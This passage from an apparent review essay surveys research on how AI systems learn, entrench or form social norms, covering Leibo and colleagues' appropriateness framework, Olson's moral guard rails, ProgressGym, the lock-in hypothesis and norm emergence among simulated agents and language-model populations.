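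For the letters, the machine can simply ask the couple how they wish to be addressed. Asking the seller doesn't help with the car, because the buyer bears the loss.

Whatever the company decides will also change the data used to train later versions. Suppose the software writes 40 of the next 100 letters and people write the other 60 as before, with 48 of those following the custom. If the software always follows the majority, 88 of the 100 letters will follow the custom. The norm will then look stronger in the training data than it was, although nobody has changed their mind. If the software always uses both names instead, only 48 letters will follow the custom, and the norm will appear to have lost its majority.

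### Fitting the norms of each community

Leibo and colleagues think that an AI system should behave appropriately, meaning the way people in a given setting expect it to. A comedy-writing assistant can make jokes that a customer-service program should not, and a program that helps write fantasy games can describe violence that would be inappropriate in a kindergarten. They compare such a system to a human moderator of an online forum, who relies partly on written rules and partly on a sense of how members have treated one another in the past.

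Leibo and colleagues prefer this idea to "alignment", the usual term in AI research for making a system do what people want. They argue partly that the problem has changed. In 2016 researchers worried that a cleaning robot might not know to throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. A language model has already picked up that sort of common sense from its training text. More importantly, they argue that alignment assumes people share some goal underneath their disagreements. They think societies have ways of settling conflicts that let them work despite disagreements no argument will remove. Anyone who tries to give machines a single set of values may therefore end up imposing one group's values on the rest.

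*Societal and technological progress* (2025) presents the same outlook through four design principles. Designers should fit a system's behaviour to its context (contextual grounding), let communities adjust it (community customization), keep updating it as norms change (continual adaptation), and divide authority over it among several bodies (polycentric governance). Under these principles, the letter-writing software might follow one rule for an embassy and another for a students' union, and the company would check both against new letters every year.

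The obvious worry is relativism. *Societal and technological progress* answers it by comparing a society to a patchwork quilt. The patches can have any pattern, but the quilt holds together only if the stitching is sound. The stitching stands for the ways groups learn, adapt and resolve conflicts, which researchers can study. The purpose of these processes is to stop conflict from getting out of control.

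That reply doesn't help much when the peace is unjust. Software fitted to the customs of the Greensboro lunch counter in 1959 would have turned black customers away. If its designers had also told it to prevent conflict, it might have classed the four students who sat down there the following February as the cause of the conflict.

A defender could answer that black residents belonged to the community too and had never agreed to the rule. Polycentric governance would also give courts and national governments a say against a local majority. Both points are fair, but someone still has to make the hard decision about which community counts and which authority prevails.

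Leibo and colleagues also hold that people can change what is appropriate among strangers by deliberate collective action, but not by acting alone. A widely used program fits neither description, because its owner can change how it addresses people in millions of letters on the same day, which no dissenter has ever been able to do.

### Fixed limits on what a machine can learn

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from the people who wrote to it. Within 15 hours it had posted that feminism was a cult and a cancer, and also that it loved feminism. It also picked up antisemitic claims from trolls, and Microsoft withdrew it the same day. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, uses Tay to argue that a system which learns norms only from data can acquire good ones only by luck, since it would learn the opposite norms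 just as readily from worse teachers.

Olson proposes giving such systems moral guard rails. These would be a few very abstract principles, such as one against harming people, that no amount of data can override. The system would still learn conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, from the people around it, because these can't be worked out from first principles. But if a troll wrote that everyone should hate some group, the system would store the remark as evidence of what some people think without letting it guide its own conduct.

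This separates what a population thinks people should do from what people actually should do. Designers could use the distinction even if they rejected guard rails. The calculation about the letters, for instance, shows only what the population thinks people should do.

Olson also proposes a test adapted from the questions Turiel asked children about moral rules and conventions. Researchers would train a system on correct judgements, then on a second set with the judgements reversed, such as that people should hit each other with bats. The second set would also include invented exceptions, such as a rule that harming people is fine in a coffee shop. A system with working guard rails should change its answers about conventions but not about harm. The paper reports no results from this test.

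He raises the main objection himself, which is that engineers would choose the principles, so the system would still depend on somebody's opinions and the guard rails would merely give the engineers a higher status than everyone else. He answers that the principles should be abstract enough to depend very little on any one society. But a principle against harm has no effect until somebody decides what counts as harm, and people in Bhubaneswar and Chicago disagreed about whether a widow does harm by eating fish.

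The test also would not detect a mistaken guard rail. A guard rail that keeps out trolls also keeps out dissenters, so if engineers in 1959 had listed the immorality of homosexual acts among their first principles, their system would have passed the test by not learning anything better.

Guard rails are easier to defend if there are few of them and they all protect people, as Hart's rules against violence do. Few of the reforms that people now count as progress required anyone to accept more violence against the innocent. A guard rail against such violence would also have mattered in Nazi Germany, where a system that kept adapting to the norms around it would have learned to persecute Jews.

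### The dilemma of consensus and progress

A short list of values cannot settle most of the decisions that machines make. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, point out that even if everyone accepted human rights, those rights would not determine how a self-driving car should weigh its passenger's life against a pedestrian's. Its engineers have to draw on other values too. People tend to trust machines whose judgements match their own, so a company that wants customers has a reason to copy the prevailing norms.

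Kenward and Sinclair think this would entrench those norms, and they argue mostly by analogy. People already hand over difficult moral decisions, as when non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to settle a medical dilemma. People also lose the habit of questioning a system that usually seems right, which is why over-reliance on autopilots has caused accidents. Formal rules tend to outlive their purpose. English employment law, for example, still contains rules that judges and legislators designed for masters and servants.

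Reformers have usually won people over by argument, example and sometimes sacrifice, none of which works on a machine. A dissenter can't embarrass software that applies a bad rule, whereas the clerk it replaced might have felt embarrassed and quietly stopped applying it.

What a machine learns also depends on whether engineers train it on what people say or what they do. Most Europeans claim to care a great deal about the environment, but Kenward and Sinclair think their behaviour falls far short of what the climate requires. A machine trained on behaviour would learn the lower standard. People who consulted it might then feel they had done enough, because a source described as ethical had approved.

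Engineers could give machines more progressive values instead, but Kenward and Sinclair see two difficulties. One is legitimacy, because there are many possible sets of progressive values, and an engineer who picks one replaces public argument with the outlook of a small group. The other is that people may reject the machine's advice. They dislike anyone who seems to claim moral superiority, as meat-eaters do with vegetarians, and they discount the opinions of outsiders, and a machine is more of an outsider than any person.

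Kenward and Sinclair mentioned the British students who protested in 2020 when an algorithm set their exam grades, though many of them had received worse grades than their teachers predicted. They knew of no research on whether people resent moral advice from machines. They also admitted there was little direct evidence about entrenchment, because few machines were yet making moral decisions.

They wrote before most people had used a chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites several later experiments in which writing with a language model, or talking to one, changed people's opinions. These results make it less likely that people will ignore a machine's moral views, but they make the other two dangers worse, because a persuasive machine can more effectively entrench a bad norm or spread its engineers' opinions.

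Anyone who accuses a machine of blocking progress needs some idea of what progress is. Kenward and Sinclair use a deliberately modest standard, by which a change in values counts as progress if it makes catastrophic suffering much less likely without leading to more violations of human rights. They don't claim that this covers every kind of progress, and it doesn't tell an engineer which values to build in.

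They suggest that software can often help people decide without calculating with moral values. The letter-writing program could show the writer both forms of address and how common each one is, then leave the choice to her. She may still tend to pick whichever form comes first, so the designers would not be entirely neutral. But the decision would remain with a person, whom a dissenter could try to persuade.

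### Training on the history of morality

Another way to avoid the dilemma would be to teach machines how norms change, rather than which ones to hold. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this progress alignment in *ProgressGym*. They collected texts written between 1221 and 2022, including books, laws and newspapers, and used them to train two language models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. Each model answered questions from a set of 5,104 about moral dilemmas, values and views of the world. The researchers reduced each model's answers to 19 numbers to measure how similar any two models' values were.

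They then set three tests for an AI system that moves through the nine centuries one at a time:

- In the first, the system has to stay close to the values of each century as it arrives.
- In the second, it scores more highly the closer it comes to the values of later centuries.
- In the third, influence runs both ways. The system learns from the stand-in for each century's people, and the researchers also train the stand-in on the system's output. They then check whether its values still move towards those of later centuries.

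The simplest methods tested just adjusted the system to each new century. Others first projected the trend in people's preferences forward, then adjusted the system to that projection. For example, if 40 per cent of people preferred one answer in one century and 50 per cent in the next, a straight-line projection gives 60 per cent for the century after.

Extrapolating brought little benefit. Under the better of two standard training techniques, the best method that extrapolated scored 31.3 on the prediction test, and the best that only followed changes in norms scored 31.7. Extrapolation did somewhat better on the third test, scoring 39.0 against 36.7. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

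Some of the difficulty comes from the materials. More than 99 per cent of the documents are in English. The researchers built every model by further training an existing one that had learned from modern text, and they found that the finished models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. A time step of a century is also very long for this purpose, since foot-binding in Tinghsien ended within about twenty years.

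A deeper problem with the scoring is that it treats whatever came later as the standard. Qiu and colleagues chose this rule to avoid assuming which direction progress takes, but the circularity objection applies to it too. With shorter time steps, a system placed in 1890 would have earned credit for anticipating the sterilisation laws. The tests can therefore measure whether a machine keeps up with moral change or foresees it, but not whether it recognises an improvement.

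Testing whether current models keep up with changing norms is still worthwhile, and opinion polls could provide the questions. A model trained on text from 2021 would probably have learned that most Republicans supported same-sex marriage and that their support had been rising for years. Republican support has since fallen below half. A tester could give the model the newer polls and check whether it revised its answer, could still describe opinion in 2021 correctly, and could state the minority's reasons in terms the minority would accept.

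### Whether feedback locks beliefs in

The letter-writing software strengthened a norm by learning from its own output. Qiu and colleagues suspect that something like this is happening on a much larger scale with language models, which learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from the users they have influenced. The lock-in hypothesis is that this loop will eventually leave a population with false beliefs that are very hard to dislodge.

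Their mathematical model shows how that could happen. Many users try to estimate some quantity. Each regularly receives new evidence of her own and consults a machine that combines everybody's opinions. She treats its answer as independent information, although it partly repeats what she and the others have already put into it. She therefore counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident. Her inflated confidence then goes back into the machine and becomes part of the answer she receives in the next round.

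Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the weight the machine gives to each user's opinion, and *b* the weight each user gives to the machine's answer, relative to a weight of 1 for her own opinion. Each trip from the users to the machine and back multiplies the influence of old opinions by *n* × *a* × *b*. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, this product is 0.25, so old opinions fade and new evidence corrects any mistakes. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, and after five trips the old opinions count about a thousand times as much as at first. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so it has less and less effect. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is greater than 1, the group never settles on the truth. In their simulations, the group became more and more confident in a false answer.

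With 100 users, the dividing line is a weight of only 0.1 on each side. The model may overstate how easily lock-in happens, because its users never talk to one another or check facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give less weight to an opinion as the group behind it grows, so the product may not rise with the number of users.

The quantity in the model also has a true value that users can keep measuring, whereas a norm can change because of what people believe about it, which could make matters worse. If a chatbot tells people that most others disapprove of a practice, and they believe it, they may begin to express disapproval themselves and so make the answer true.

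Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 simulated people, all played by a small language model. They began with opinions on four topics, taken from an online debating forum, including whether a falling population would be good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had access to all their opinions and summarised them. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the range. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and some of the convergence may reflect the biases of the model that played every part.

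The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 conversations between a chatbot and 167,062 people over about a year. If the loop exists, what people write about morality, politics and religion should become less varied, and variety should fall faster whenever a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. On the main measure, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards after each of the three version changes the researchers could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six variants of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

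The researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred. What people type is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, since users may only have learned which questions the chatbot answers well. Qiu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a browser extension would alter the chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. Lock-in is a danger with a clear mechanism, but without such an experiment there is still little evidence that it has changed a moral norm.

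### Machines that form norms of their own

Machines can also develop norms by interacting with one another. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied simulated agents that plant and eat berries. Unlike in the earlier experiments with poisonous berries and silly rules, the researchers did not choose the norms. The berries came in three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it occupied, so all the agents benefited from planting the same colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. No agent got extra reward from blue. Planting took time that an agent could have spent eating.

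An agent could punish another by hitting it with a beam, and all agents could see a record of every punishment. Each agent learned from this record to predict whether the group would punish what another agent was doing. It then earned a small reward for punishing when the group would have done so, and lost twice as much for punishing when the group would not.

Groups of these agents were better at settling on one colour than groups without the prediction mechanism, and they earned more. They did not punish more often in this game, so the gain seems to have come from punishing more consistently. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which accidental early patterns, from when the agents were acting almost at random, grew into norms. Some groups settled on blue, which every agent liked less than one of the alternatives. Boyd and Richerson had shown that punishment can keep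 almost any rule in place once it is common, and in this game learning from each other's sanctions was enough for agents to arrive at a bad one.

The researchers stopped the prediction mechanism from learning after 50 million steps. When they let it keep learning in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, earnings rose at first and then fell. They could not establish why. One possibility is that when an offence disappears, the mechanism gets no more examples of it and gradually loses the ability to recognise it, so the offence comes back.

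This result fits poorly with the principle of continual adaptation, because the agents did better when part of their learning stopped. But agents that no longer update what they have learned about the norm would keep treating blue as the rule even if all of them were later rewarded only for red. A designer might keep old examples of sanctions in the training data so that the system can keep learning without forgetting, but would then have to decide which old sanctions should still count.

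Language models can arrive at conventions without any such mechanism. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game in which Centola's human players had named faces. Two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round, and the fourth took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

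The groups developed preferences that their members had not shown individually. In one version, the agents could choose only between Q and M. At the first encounter, agents running on one of the models chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, no different from chance, so a company that tested a single copy of the model for bias would have found none. By the third encounter this had risen to about 56 per cent, because the agents responded differently to the same history of successes and failures when the two letters were swapped. Groups then tended to settle on M.

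Ashery and colleagues also introduced committed minorities, which always used the other letter. The share needed to overturn a convention varied from 2 per cent in one case, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent in another, which is a majority. The human groups in Centola's experiment had needed roughly a quarter. Some of Ashery's groups abandoned an established letter without any committed agents, because the agents were so strongly drawn to the other one.

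These agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, and they were choosing letters, so the figures are weak evidence of how a group of machines would treat a norm of honesty or fairness. Ashery and colleagues note that efforts to teach language models human norms have had mixed results, and that AI agents still have difficulty representing multiple cultures and changing norms. They recommend studying mixed groups of people and machines, where a convention that began among the machines could spread to the people.

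*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, finds that how firmly a convention holds depends on which alternative it faces. The same group may resist one alternative and easily adopt another, so a threshold measured against only one alternative can make a convention look more secure than it is.
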